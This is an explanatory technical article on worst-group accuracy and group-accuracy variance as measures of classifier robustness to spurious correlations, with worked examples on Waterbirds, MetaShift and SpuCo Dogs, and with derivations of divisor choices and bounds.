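# Variance of accuracy across groups and worst-group accuracy as measures of robustness to spurious correlations

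## Groups, spurious correlations and the need for a summary number

Researchers use worst-group accuracy and group-accuracy variance to judge whether a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. For both metrics, the evaluator sorts the test examples into groups, measures the classifier's accuracy on each group, and summarizes the results in a single number. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest group accuracy, and group-accuracy variance measures how spread out the group accuracies are.

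The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case from medical imaging, in which neural networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals, and not on signs of the disease. The survey formally defines a spurious attribute as one that does not itself predict the label and that occurs with more than one label. A model that predicts from the attribute alone must therefore get some examples wrong. Dividing the test set into groups is useful because it is predictable which examples the model will get wrong.

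### Waterbirds and its four groups

The usual teaching example is an artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, here meaning seabirds and waterfowl, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

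A group is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, list their sizes:

| Group | Background points to | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | the right label (aligned) | 1,057 | 642 |
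| Waterbirds on land | the wrong label (conflicting) | 56 | 642 |
| Landbirds on water | the wrong label (conflicting) | 184 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on land | the right label (aligned) | 3,498 | 2,255 |

Terms for the groups vary between papers. *Mind the Tail* (2026) calls waterbirds on land "bias-conflicting", while *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) calls the two aligned groups "majority" and the two conflicting ones "minority". "Aligned" and "conflicting" are safer terms for a test set, because the conflicting groups there need not be small. In Waterbirds, for example, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that the rare groups would have enough images for a reasonable estimate of accuracy. They could do this only because they generated the images themselves.

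The counts also differ between copies of the dataset, slightly in training and more in validation. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water in training, with the conflicting groups unchanged. Its validation set has 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the version that Liu, Liu and colleagues describe. It therefore helps to check the group sizes before comparing two papers on "Waterbirds".

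### Why the average is not enough

A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background gets every aligned image right and every conflicting image wrong. If the test images came in the same proportions as the training images, its accuracy would still be 95.0%, since 4,555 of the 4,795 training images are aligned.

The same classifier can look better or worse depending on which average is reported, and at least three are in use. Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy of each group on the test set, then weight the groups by their share of the training set, which undoes the artificial balance of the test set. Another option is plain accuracy over all 5,794 test images. A third is group-balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the per-group accuracies. The table uses the group counts above to compare these averages with worst-group accuracy for three invented classifiers. All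 figures are per cent.

| Invented classifier | Weighted by training share | Over all test images | Group-balanced | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the background | 95.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Wrong on every waterbird on land, otherwise perfect | 98.8 | 88.9 | 75.0 | 0 |
| 90% right in every group | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The training-weighted average ranks the classifier with equal accuracy across groups last. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so failing on all of them lowers the average by only 1.2 percentage points. Group-balanced accuracy does better, but a classifier that fails completely on one of the four groups and is perfect on the rest scores 75%, the same as one that is 75% accurate on every group. "Average accuracy" is close to uninterpretable on this benchmark without a definition, so any figure reported under that name needs the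 definition used in its paper.

Real networks show a milder form of the same behavior. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual method of minimizing average training loss. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. If that group was waterbirds on land, its errors account for less than half a percentage point of the 2.7% average error.

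The same pattern appeared on two datasets that nobody had built to show it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In MultiNLI, a language dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The spurious attribute is negation, because words such as "never" are unusually common in contradictions. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of negation gives six groups. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

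The accuracy gap between groups appeared only on new examples. On all three datasets, the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. Per-group accuracies are therefore informative about spurious correlations only when the evaluator measures them on held-out data. The evaluator also needs to know the attribute of every test example, which for many datasets means paying someone to annotate it.

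### How worst-group accuracy became the standard

Written out, the measure is very simple. For a classifier $f$ with accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ on group $g$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f).$$

Sagawa and colleagues chose the minimum because of the training method they were studying, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training assumes that future examples will come in the same mix of groups as the training examples. Group DRO allows any mix of those groups and looks for the model with the lowest loss on its least favourable mix. The loss on a mix is a weighted mean of the group losses, which can never exceed the largest of them, so the least favourable mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

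The same argument applies to accuracy, with the signs reversed. Suppose a model is 99%, 95%, 90% and 60% accurate on four groups. Its accuracy on any mix of them lies between 60% and 99%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any change in group proportions, provided that the groups are the right ones and the examples within each group stay the same in kind. The bound does not cover new kinds of examples, such as a bird on a snowfield.

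Sagawa and colleagues credit earlier work with using group DRO for shifts in label frequency and shifts between data sources. In 2019, they applied it to groups defined by a label and a spurious attribute, in networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and reported both average and worst-group accuracy for three datasets.

Later papers adopted both the datasets and the measure. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) used the same versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI and aimed for low worst-group error, which is one minus worst-group accuracy. It also used this measure to choose settings such as the learning rate, on a validation set with group labels, so the versions of the models in its results table were selected by worst-group accuracy. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi,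 Xue and colleagues, 2023) called improving worst-group accuracy "a central objective" of research on spurious correlations.

Papers from 2026 still use worst-group accuracy. The stated objective of *HSFM* is to maximize it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, by Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, puts it ahead of average accuracy in its main results on Waterbirds and CelebA. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* and, in October, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also report both measures.

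Group-accuracy variance is a much less common measure, which Liu, Liu and colleagues report alongside worst-group and average accuracy. It measures how far the per-group accuracies lie from their unweighted mean. It is zero when the model is equally accurate on every group and grows as the accuracies spread out (the formula is under "Computing the two measures"). Liu, Liu and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that a model uses meaningful features and is less influenced by spurious ones. Fairness research has related ideas, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues point out that it often explicitly aims to equalize the loss across groups. Raising worst-group accuracy is a different aim from making the groups equal, and a model can achieve either without the other.

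### Four more datasets

Waterbirds has only two labels, and its spurious correlation has exceptions, so Liu, Liu and colleagues also test on datasets that are harder in some way.

Waterbirds-100% keeps the validation and test sets of Waterbirds but has no conflicting images in training, only 1,101 waterbirds on water and 3,694 landbirds on land. The original version is then called Waterbirds-95%. The task in SpuCo Dogs is to tell small dogs from big dogs. Its training set has 10,000 images in each aligned group (small dogs indoors, big dogs outdoors) and 500 in each conflicting group, and its test set has 500 in every group. The task in MetaShift is to tell cats from dogs. The training cats appear with sofas and beds, and the training dogs appear with a pair of objects that differs between the four subsets, from cabinets and beds in the easiest to boats and surfboards in the hardest. All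 the test animals, 201 cats and 259 dogs, appear with shelves. Spawrious has four dog breeds on six kinds of background, in six subsets, and its test images show breeds on backgrounds they did not appear on in training.

SpuCo Dogs and both versions of Waterbirds have four test groups, MetaShift has two, and Spawrious has four or eight depending on the subset. A minimum or variance over two numbers is not quite comparable to one over eight.

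Waterbirds-100% also raises a problem of principle, which Liu, Liu and colleagues illustrate with a thought experiment. A model is trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, labelled 0 and 1. If the task were instead to tell water from land, every image would keep the same label. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two tasks, so the data can't correct a model that learns the background. The 56 waterbirds on land in the original training set are few, but they are evidence about which task is meant. Without them, that evidence has to come from outside the labelled images.

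### The methods in the comparisons

Eleven training methods recur in the results discussed later. They differ most in how much they need to know about groups.

| Method | What it does | Group labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | It minimizes the average loss over all training examples. | None |
| Upweighting (UW) | It samples every group equally often, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. | On all training examples |
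| Group DRO | It minimizes the loss of whichever training group has the highest loss. | On all training examples |
| IRM (invariant risk minimization) | It looks for features that predict the label equally well in different environments. | Environment labels on the training examples |
| CVaR DRO (after "conditional value at risk") | It minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of training examples, those with the highest loss. | None for training |
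| LfF (Learning from Failure) | It trains one deliberately biased model and gives more weight, in a second model, to the examples that the biased one finds hard. | None for training |
| JTT (Just Train Twice) | It trains briefly by ERM, then trains again with extra weight on the examples that the first model got wrong. | On a validation set, for tuning |
| CnC (Correct-n-Contrast) | It uses an ERM model to find examples with the same label but different spurious features, and trains a second model to represent them alike. | On a validation set, for tuning |
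| DFR (deep feature reweighting) | It freezes a trained network and retrains only the last layer on a group-balanced set. | On the set used for retraining |
| GALS | It brings in a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. | None for training |
| SupER (Superclass-guided Embedding Representation) | It uses a vision-language model to separate features of the broader category, such as "bird", from all others, and predicts from the category features alone. | None for training |

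A method marked "none" in the last column may still have been tuned or selected using group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that group labels on the validation set were essential for tuning JTT and related methods, even though training does not use them. Liu, Liu and colleagues stopped training their method, SupER, when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. They explain that the method does not require this and that they did it for a fair comparison with earlier work. The published scores still come from models selected with group labels, and a user without such labels may not be able to match them.

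## Computing the two measures

An evaluator gets both measures from the same list of per-group accuracies, in five steps:

1. Fix the list of groups, normally every combination of label and attribute that occurs in the test set.
2. Run the classifier on the test set and count, for each group $g$, the examples $n_g$ and the correct answers $c_g$.
3. Divide to get the group's accuracy, $a_g = c_g / n_g$.
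4. Take the lowest $a_g$, which is the worst-group accuracy.
5. Take the variance of the $a_g$, counting each group once.

For $K$ groups with group-balanced accuracy $\bar{a} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_g a_g$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g}\left(a_g - \bar{a}\right)^2.$$

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives the same formula in a comparison of ways to summarize how a model's performance differs between social groups.

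### A worked example

Suppose a bird classifier gives these results on an invented test set of 1,800 images:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy (%) | Deviation from 84.75 | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 200 | 190 | 95 | 10.25 | 105.06 |
| Waterbirds on land | 200 | 130 | 65 | −19.75 | 390.06 |
| Landbirds on water | 700 | 560 | 80 | −4.75 | 22.56 |
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 | 99 | 14.25 | 203.06 |

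Worst-group accuracy is 65%. The group-balanced accuracy is (95 + 65 + 80 + 99) / 4 = 84.75%. The squared deviations from this mean add up to 720.75, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 240.25 squared percentage points. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 15.5 percentage points, which is easier to interpret because it is in the same unit as the accuracies.

Accuracy over all 1,800 images is 87.4%, but the variance formula does not include that figure. Using it instead of 84.75 would raise the variance to 249.5.

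The variance also depends on the unit. With accuracies written as fractions (0.95, 0.65 and so on) instead of percentages, it is 0.024, smaller by a factor of 10,000. Liu and colleagues put a per cent sign in the captions of their variance tables, but the entries are in squared percentage points. Their 778.1 for ERM on Waterbirds-100% corresponds to a standard deviation of 27.9 percentage points.

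Other summaries of the same four accuracies are easy to confuse with these two. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups is 99 − 65 = 34 points. Lum and colleagues also list the mean absolute deviation, here 12.25 points, and the largest absolute deviation from the mean, here 19.75 points. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses "accuracy gap" for average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, here 87.4 − 65 = 22.4 points.

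### Which groups to count

The list of groups should come from the test set, because the training set may lack some of them. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of several benchmarks and left the test data unchanged. They computed worst-group accuracy over all test groups, including the one the model never saw. A minimum over the training groups would have left out the group the experiment was about. If a group has no test examples, its accuracy is undefined, and the evaluator should report it as missing.

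*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) computes worst-group accuracy by the steps above and also reports it for a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Correcting a bird's label moves the image to another group, so both measures can change even if the classifier's predictions do not.

Two other quantities sometimes stand in for worst-group accuracy, and both can be higher:

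- **Accuracy on the conflicting examples, pooled.** In the worked example this is 690 correct out of 900, or 76.7%, compared with a minimum of 65%. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* describes worst-group accuracy in one sentence as accuracy on test samples whose spurious attribute went with the other class in training, and in the next as accuracy on the lowest-performing group. These agree only if there is a single conflicting group and it is also the worst one.
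- **Worst-class accuracy**, the lowest accuracy on any label. The same paper uses it for comparisons where no group labels are available. In the example, accuracy is 80% on waterbirds and 89.5% on landbirds, so worst-class accuracy is 80%. Each class accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its groups, so worst-class accuracy can never be lower than worst-group accuracy.

### Dividing by K − 1 or by K

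The minimum has no divisor, but the variance does, and both versions are in use. Dividing by $K$ instead of $K-1$ would reduce the variance in the worked example from 240.25 to 180.2. The ratio between the two versions is $K/(K-1)$:

| Number of groups | Variance with K − 1, relative to K | Standard deviation with K − 1, relative to K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
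| 16 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

The choice between dividing by $K$ and $K-1$ can't change the ranking of methods on one dataset, because every method has the same number of groups there. It matters when comparing variances from two papers, or from two datasets with different numbers of groups. By default, NumPy's variance function divides by $K$ and the one in pandas divides by $K-1$.

Statisticians divide by $K-1$ when they use a sample to estimate the variance of a larger population. The four groups of Waterbirds are the whole population, so dividing by $K$ would be just as defensible. It would also make the largest possible variance 2,500 squared points for any even number of groups, reached when half the groups are at 0% and half at 100%. With $K-1$, the maximum is 5,000 for two groups and 3,333 for four. The reason to prefer $K-1$ here is comparability with the SupER tables, which appear to use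 it (see the reconstruction below).

In federated learning, where many devices or organizations jointly train one model on data that stays with them, the divisor hardly matters. With 200 clients, dividing by $N-1$ instead of the number of clients $N$ would raise the variance by half a per cent. *FedMABA* (2024) divides by $N$ in its variance over clients. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) uses the variance of accuracy across devices as its main measure of uniformity, and aims to make accuracy more uniform while keeping the average the same or similar. Lum and colleagues reviewed fairness papers and open-source tools in 2022 and found none that used the variance to summarize differences between groups.

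### Weighting groups by size

An evaluator could also weight each group by its share $p_g$ of the test set:

$$\mathrm{Var}_p = \sum_g p_g\left(a_g - \sum_h p_h a_h\right)^2.$$

Weighting the variance by group size can hide low accuracy on a rare group. If four groups have accuracies of 90%, 90%, 90% and 50%, counting each group once gives a mean of 80% and a variance of (100 + 100 + 100 + 900) / 3 = 400 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of 20 points. If the group with 50% accuracy makes up 1% of the test set, the weighted mean is 89.6% and the weighted variance is about 16, a standard deviation of about 4 points.

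Very little of that drop comes from the divisor, since the unweighted variance with divisor $K$ would still be 300. If one group with share $p$ has accuracy $d$ points below the others, which all have the same accuracy, the weighted variance is $p(1-p)d^2$. For small $p$, this is nearly proportional to $p$, however badly the model does on that group.

The weighted variance measures how much group accuracy varies across randomly drawn test examples. Like average accuracy, it gives little weight to rare groups, even though the evaluator is usually looking for a rare conflicting group. *FedMABA* gives each client its own weight in the training objective but counts all clients equally when computing the variance.

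### Averaging over several training runs

Researchers usually train a model several times with different random seeds, because results vary between runs. They can compute each measure for every run and average the results, or average each group's accuracy over the runs and compute the measure once. The two methods can give different values for worst-group accuracy and for the variance across groups, but they give the same value for group-balanced accuracy.

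Two invented runs whose average is the worked example show how:

| | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 95 | 55 | 90 | 99 | 55 | 406.9 |
| Run 2 | 95 | 75 | 70 | 99 | 70 | 206.9 |
| Mean of the two results | | | | | 62.5 | 306.9 |
| Computed from the mean accuracies | 95 | 65 | 80 | 99 | 65 | 240.25 |

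The mean of the per-run minima is at most the minimum of the groups' mean accuracies. In each run, the minimum is no higher than any group's accuracy, so its average over runs is no higher than any group's mean accuracy, including the lowest. The two values are equal only if the same group is the worst, or tied for worst, in every run. In the example, the worst group changes from waterbirds on land to landbirds on water, and the two values differ by 2.5 points.

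The mean of the per-run variances is at least the variance of the mean accuracies. Averaging lets opposite movements cancel: waterbirds on land gained 20 points between the runs and landbirds on water lost 20, so both look steadier in the averages than they were in either run. The excess has an exact form. Write each accuracy in run $r$ as the group's mean over runs plus a remainder $e_{g,r}$. Then

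$$\text{mean of per-run variances} = \text{variance of mean accuracies} + \text{mean over runs of } \mathrm{Var}_g(e_{g,r}),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_g$ is the variance across groups within one run. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if every group moves up or down by the same amount from run to run. Here the remainders are 0, −10, 10 and 0 in one run and the reverse in the other. Their variance is 200/3 = 66.7, which is the difference between 306.9 and 240.25.

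Computing each measure per run and then averaging is usually better, because a user gets a model from a single run. If a paper also reports each group's mean accuracy across runs, readers can compute the measures from those means too.

### Spread across groups, runs and datasets

Benchmark papers report at least three kinds of spread in similar words, and only the spread across groups measures how unequally a model treats them. Liu and colleagues' results for ERM on MetaShift contain all three:

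| What varies | Published figure | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, on the hardest subset | Worst-group accuracy 52.6 ± 2.6 | 2.6 |
| The four MetaShift subsets | Worst-group accuracy 67.3 ± 12.2 | 12.2 |
| The two test groups, on the hardest subset | Variance 722.1 | 26.9 |

The 26.9 is the square root of the published variance. Liu and colleagues use the spread across subsets (3.7 points for SupER and 12.2 for ERM) to argue that SupER is more robust as the spurious correlation becomes harder to avoid learning. This spread measures stability between datasets, so a model could have the same worst-group accuracy on all four subsets and still have a large gap between cats and dogs on each.

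The figure in brackets after an accuracy can leave out a much larger source of variation. Mahajan and colleagues report ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 43.0% (0.2). The 43.0% is an average over four versions of the dataset, each with a different group removed from training. The 0.2 covers only variation across random seeds, while results for the four versions range from 28.0% to 67.0%.

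It is also a standard error, whereas Liu and colleagues report standard deviations. A standard error over three runs is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{3}$, so the same variation between runs looks about 42% smaller when reported as a standard error.

### Recovering an unstated convention

Liu and colleagues' variance tables don't specify a divisor, but for a dataset with two groups, a reader can work it out from the other published numbers. The calculation below reconstructs it for the hardest MetaShift subset, (d), whose test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs.

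ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 52.6%, an average accuracy of 69.2% and a variance of 722.1. Suppose that the average is over all 460 test images and that dogs, the larger group, are the worse one. Accuracy on cats must then be

$$\frac{460 \times 69.2 - 259 \times 52.6}{201} = 90.6\%.$$

The two groups' accuracies differ by 38.0 points. Each accuracy lies half that gap from the mean, so the variance is the gap squared over 2 (722) with divisor $K-1$ and the gap squared over 4 (361) with divisor $K$. Only the value computed with $K-1$ matches the reported variance.

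A second check doesn't depend on the group sizes or on how the paper defines average accuracy. With divisor $K$, a variance of 722.1 requires a gap of 53.7 points between the two groups. The worst group's accuracy is 52.6%, so the better group's would have to be 106.3%, which is impossible. The table repeats both checks for all seven methods with published results on this subset.

| Method | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Published variance | Reconstructed variance (dogs worse, K − 1) | Better group's accuracy if the divisor were K (%) |
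|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.6 | 69.2 | 722.1 | 722 | 106.3 |
| CVaR DRO | 54.7 | 69.8 | 599.7 | 597 | 103.7 |
| LfF | 59.5 | 69.1 | 258.8 | 241 | 91.7 |
| GALS | 50.0 | 69.1 | 955.6 | 955 | 111.8 |
| JTT | 53.0 | 69.3 | 699.8 | 696 | 105.9 |
| CnC | 49.6 | 66.7 | 769.6 | 766 | 105.1 |
| SupER | 71.4 | 76.6 | 49.4 | 71 | 85.5 |

Five of the seven rows are inconsistent with a divisor of $K$ and match a divisor of $K-1$ to within 1%. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because rounding in the published accuracies could move the ERM figure by about 9 in either direction.

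Rounding doesn't explain why LfF and SupER fit less well, but the order of averaging might. If the paper averaged per-run variances, its figures should exceed the reconstructed ones, and by more where the runs differ more. The next-hardest subset, (c), has the same test groups and shows this pattern. CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy varied by only 0.2 points between runs, and its published variance of 237.7 is close to the reconstructed 236. The published and reconstructed variances are 128.6 and 97 for JTT, whose worst-group accuracy varied by 4.6 points, 411.8 and 358 for ERM (5.9 points), and 262.5 and 212 for CnC (6.8 points).

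The same explanation would account for SupER's variance on subset (d) if cats were its worse group in some or all runs. If cats were worse in every run, the reconstructed variance would be 43, a little below the published 49.4. This doesn't prove how the paper averaged its runs, but anyone comparing a new model with these tables should divide by $K-1$ and average the per-run variances.

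## What each measure captures and misses

Any single number that summarizes four or eight group accuracies loses information, even when the evaluator knows each accuracy exactly. (Real test sets add chance error, the subject of "How very small groups distort both measures".) Lum and colleagues divide summaries of group differences into extremum measures, which depend on the highest or lowest values, and variability measures, which depend on the spread of all the values. Worst-group accuracy is an extremum measure and variance is a variability measure, but the two are linked because a group far below the mean also adds to the variance.

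### How the mean and variance limit the worst group

Suppose $K$ groups have group-balanced accuracy $m$ and variance $v$, with divisor $K-1$. The worst group's accuracy $w$ then lies in a fixed range:

$$m-(K-1)\sqrt{v/K}\;\le\; w\;\le\; m-\sqrt{v/K}.$$

Both ends follow from a short argument about $d = m - w$, the worst group's distance below the mean.

For the lower end, the other $K-1$ groups must together lie $d$ above the mean, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Their squared deviations have the smallest possible sum when each group takes an equal part, $d/(K-1)$. The sum of all squared deviations is $(K-1)v$, so

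$$(K-1)v \;\ge\; d^2+\frac{d^2}{K-1}=\frac{K}{K-1}d^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d\le (K-1)\sqrt{v/K}.$$

The upper end comes from measuring each group's accuracy from the worst group's. These distances are nonnegative and sum to $Kd$, so their squares sum to at most the square of that total, $K^2d^2$. Measuring from the mean instead lowers the sum of squares by $Kd^2$, so $(K-1)v \le K(K-1)d^2$ and $d \ge \sqrt{v/K}$.

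Worst-group accuracy equals the lower bound when one group does worse than the others and the others are all equal. It equals the upper bound when $K-1$ groups tie for worst and one group does better. Bounds of this type also apply outside machine learning. *Some central moments inequalities with applications* (2025) extends a theorem of Wolkowicz and Styan about ordered lists of numbers from the variance to higher even powers of the deviations.

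With two groups, the mean $m$ and variance $v$ determine the worst-group accuracy, which is $m-\sqrt{v/2}$. MetaShift has two test groups, so readers can calculate the worst-group accuracy from any paper that reports group-balanced accuracy and variance on it. With four groups, the worst-group accuracy lies between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. In the worked example, the group accuracies are 95, 65, 80 and 99, with a mean of 84.75 and a standard deviation of 15.5. This puts the worst-group accuracy between 61.5 and 77.0, and the true value is 65.

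SpuCo Dogs is well suited to checking the formula against published results because its test set has 500 images in each of four groups, so average accuracy is group-balanced. The bounds below are calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures.

| Method | Mean (%) | Variance | Bounds on the worst group (%) | Published worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 603.9 | 40.5 to 65.1 | 54.5 |
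| CnC | 82.0 | 261.7 | 57.7 to 73.9 | 65.6 |
| DFR | 83.3 | 282.9 | 58.1 to 74.9 | 71.3 |
| SupER | 76.0 | 28.4 | 68.0 to 73.3 | 69.7 |
| Group DRO | 87.6 | 10.0 | 82.9 to 86.0 | 83.8 |
| UW | 87.4 | 6.5 | 83.6 to 86.1 | 84.7 |

With four groups, the mean and variance of accuracy limit worst-group accuracy to a range exactly one standard deviation wide. For Group DRO that range is about 3 points, so worst-group accuracy adds little to the mean and variance. For ERM it is almost 25 points, so worst-group accuracy adds much more.

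The published figures are averages over training runs. The lower bound still holds for these averages if the variance is also averaged over runs, but the upper bound can fail when the variance differs a lot between runs.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which often narrows the range of possible worst-group accuracies further. For ERM to reach the upper end of 65.1%, its best group would need an accuracy of 114%. With the 100% limit, ERM's worst group can be at most 56.1%, close to the published 54.5%. If the averages are treated as a single run, the mean, variance and worst-group accuracy nearly determine all four group accuracies: 54.5%, about 58%, and two values between 97% and 100%. ERM must therefore have had two poor groups. A model that relied on indoor and outdoor backgrounds would produce this pattern, but the three numbers don't show which two groups were poor.

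The DFR row fails the same check. If four accuracies have a mean of 83.3% and a minimum of 71.3%, their variance is at most 207 (when they are 71.3%, 71.3%, 90.6% and 100%). The published variance is 282.9, so no single model can have all three figures. DFR's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, and averaging over runs that differ this much may explain some or all of the mismatch. Readers would need the per-group accuracies before relying on that row.

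### Different models with the same score

Some invented sets of four accuracies show what each measure leaves out:

| Group accuracies (%) | Mean | Worst group | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 95, 95, 95 | 86.25 | 60 | 306.25 |
| 60, 60, 60, 95 | 68.75 | 60 | 306.25 |
| 60, 80, 80, 80 | 75 | 60 | 100 |
| 90, 70, 70, 70 | 75 | 70 | 100 |
| 95, 95, 95, 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 55, 55, 55, 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

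Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on how many groups do badly. The model in the first row fails one group and the model in the second row fails three, but both have a worst-group accuracy of 60%. Their variances are also identical, so reporting both measures would not distinguish the models. Only their mean accuracies differ, by 17.5 points. The rows show the two extreme patterns from the bounds, with one group below the rest in the first row and one group above the rest in the second.

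The third and fourth rows show that variance is the same whether one group is 20 points below three equal groups or 20 points above them. An evaluator looking for a spurious correlation is usually worried about the first case, where worst-group accuracy is 10 points lower even though the mean is the same.

Variance also doesn't measure how accurate a model is overall. Raising or lowering every group's accuracy by the same number of points leaves the variance unchanged. A model that is 55% accurate on every group, which is barely better than chance on a balanced two-class task, therefore has the same variance of zero as one that is 95% accurate on every group.

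Accuracy on any mix of the same groups can't fall below worst-group accuracy. Variance alone gives no such guarantee, but the mean $m$ and variance $v$ across $K$ groups together do. Worst-group accuracy, and therefore accuracy on any mix, is at least $m-(K-1)\sqrt{v/K}$. This bound is useful when a paper reports only the mean and variance, but it is often much lower than the actual worst-group accuracy. For ERM on SpuCo Dogs, the bound is 40.5%, while the actual worst-group accuracy is 54.5%.

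Worst-group accuracy also doesn't change when only other groups improve. If a new training method raises the second-worst group from 61% to 90% while the worst stays at 60%, the score is still 60%. Improving a group that was already accurate may even raise the variance, as "When low variance comes from lower accuracy" explains.

### One failing group among many

The more groups there are, the less a single failure adds to the variance. Suppose one group has accuracy $d$ points below $K-1$ others that are all equal. The mean is then $d/K$ points below the good groups, and the failing group is $(K-1)d/K$ points below the mean. Adding the squared deviations and dividing by $K-1$ gives

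$$v=\frac{1}{K-1}\left[(K-1)\frac{d^2}{K^2}+\frac{(K-1)^2d^2}{K^2}\right]=\frac{d^2}{K}.$$

For a group 40 points below all the others:

| Number of groups | Variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 400 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 200 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0 |

Worst-group accuracy is the same in every row. This dilution is separate from the effect of weighting groups by size, since every group here has equal weight.

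The same variance allows a much larger failure in one group when there are more groups. In Waterbirds, which has four groups, a variance of 16 squared points could mean that one group is 8 points below three equal ones. Among 100 groups, it could mean a 40-point failure in one group, or a difference of about 8 points between one half of the groups and the other. It therefore bounds the worst group's accuracy only loosely, between 0.4 and 39.6 points below the mean.

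An isolated failure in one group adds less to the variance as the number of groups grows, which is a problem because a summary is most useful when there are many groups. Lum and colleagues note that people can judge a handful of large groups from the individual results, but not from a long bar chart for each of many candidate models. The number of groups grows quickly when race, gender and age band are combined. An evaluator with many groups can report the minimum accuracy alongside the variance, or list the few lowest groups by name. Variances from datasets with different numbers of groups should also be compared with care, since the same isolated failure produces half as much variance in an eight-group subset of Spawrious as in Waterbirds, which has four groups.

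### Splitting the variance by label, attribute and alignment

Neither measure depends on which group has which accuracy. Swapping the accuracies of two groups leaves the minimum and the variance unchanged, but it can change what one should conclude about the model.

For two labels and two attributes, there is an exact way to put this information back. Compute three differences between pairs of groups:

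- $L$, the mean accuracy on the two landbird groups minus the mean on the two waterbird groups;
- $B$, the mean on the two water backgrounds minus the mean on the two land backgrounds;
- $A$, the mean on the two aligned groups minus the mean on the two conflicting groups.

Every group's accuracy is the overall mean plus or minus $L/2$, plus or minus $B/2$, and plus or minus $A/2$. When one adds up the squared deviations over the four groups, the products of different terms cancel, which leaves

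$$v=\frac{L^2+B^2+A^2}{3}.$$

Statisticians call the last term an interaction, because it measures how the effect of the background depends on the label. The worked example splits like this:

| Part | Means (%) | Difference (points) | Contribution to the variance | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Landbirds 89.5, waterbirds 80 | 9.5 | 30.1 | 12.5% |
| Background | Water 87.5, land 82 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 4.2% |
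| Alignment | Aligned 97, conflicting 72.5 | 24.5 | 200.1 | 83.3% |

Most of this model's variance therefore comes from the difference between aligned and conflicting images, as one would expect if it relied on the background. Rearranging the same four accuracies gives a different picture:

| Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Aligned minus conflicting (points) | Share of the variance |
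|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 65 | 80 | 99 | 24.5 | 83.3% |
| 80 | 65 | 95 | 99 | 9.5 | 12.5% |
| 80 | 65 | 99 | 95 | 5.5 | 4.2% |

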